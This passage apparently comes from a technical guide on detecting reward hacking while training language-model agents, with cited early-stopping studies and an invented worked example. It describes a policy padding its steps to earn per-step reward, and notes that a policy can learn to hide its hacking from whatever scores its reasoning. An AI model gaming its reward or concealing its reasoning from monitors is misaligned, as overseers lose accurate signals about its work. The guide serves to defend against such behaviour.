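Half of the rollouts selected for reading should be random, and the other half should be failures that received a high added reward, because hacks are most likely to appear there. Rewarding the reasoning text can make it less useful for monitoring, because a policy can learn to hide its hacking from whatever scores that text.

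The checks have to be frequent. In a legal reasoning run described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. A first check at step 100 of the 476-step run would have missed the best of these checkpoints.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run when its score on held-out tasks falls twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. In their simulation, this rule caught 99% of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the hacking runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The simulated hacking runs all had a clear peak followed by a decline, so real runs will be harder to classify.

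### A worked example

Suppose the online shop agent trains on the outcome reward plus the sum of its step scores. Each step scores between 0 and 1, and a rollout can have at most 30 steps, so the added reward can't exceed 30. At each checkpoint, the agent attempts each of the same 500 held-out tasks once. All the numbers are invented.

| Training step | Success | Added reward | Share of maximum reward | Gap, in points | Steps per rollout | Tokens per rollout | Finished |
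|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 4.0 | 13% | −18 | 8 | 2,100 | 97% |
| 100 | 38% | 5.4 | 18% | −20 | 9 | 2,400 | 97% |
| 150 | 43% | 7.2 | 24% | −19 | 12 | 3,200 | 95% |
| 200 | 39% | 10.8 | 36% | −3 | 18 | 4,900 | 86% |
| 250 | 32% | 16.2 | 54% | +22 | 27 | 7,600 | 68% |

The gap is the share of the maximum reward earned minus the success rate. It stays almost constant until step 150, then rises quickly. By step 200 the run is already going wrong, even though the gap is close to zero and the two measures might seem to agree well.

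The rule of two falls would stop this run at step 250, but the trainer should pause it at step 200. The four-point fall in success rate could be due to chance, since each success rate has a standard error of about two points. However, the completion rate has dropped by nine points, far more than chance would explain, and rollouts are 50% longer than at the previous checkpoint.

Dividing the added reward by the number of steps the agent takes helps to locate the problem. The average score per step is 0.5 at training step 50 and 0.6 at every later checkpoint, so after training step 100 the agent earns more only by taking more steps. Among finished rollouts, the success rate is 45% at training steps 150 and 200 and 47% at training step 250. The agent can apparently still do the task but often runs out of steps first. This comparison is not conclusive, because the finished rollouts may come from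 the easier tasks.

The trainer should go back to the checkpoint from step 150 and change the reward before continuing, preferably by giving the step bonus only to successful rollouts and basing it on the lowest step score. Lowering the weight on the step scores would still leave some reward for padding. The trainer could also fade the bonus out from step 150. A second run from the same checkpoint, with only the outcome reward, would show whether the step scores are still useful. The final comparison should use fresh tasks, because the trainer chose the checkpoint for its high score on these 500.

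If the score per step rises while success falls and the number of steps stays the same, the scorer probably overrates a style or a type of mistake. The trainer can then label some of the policy's recent rollouts and retrain the PRM on them, or use a different scorer. If rollouts become very short, the reward probably needs to depend more on finishing the task. If the added reward rises but success has stayed flat since the start of the run, the signal isn't helping, and the trainer can remove it.
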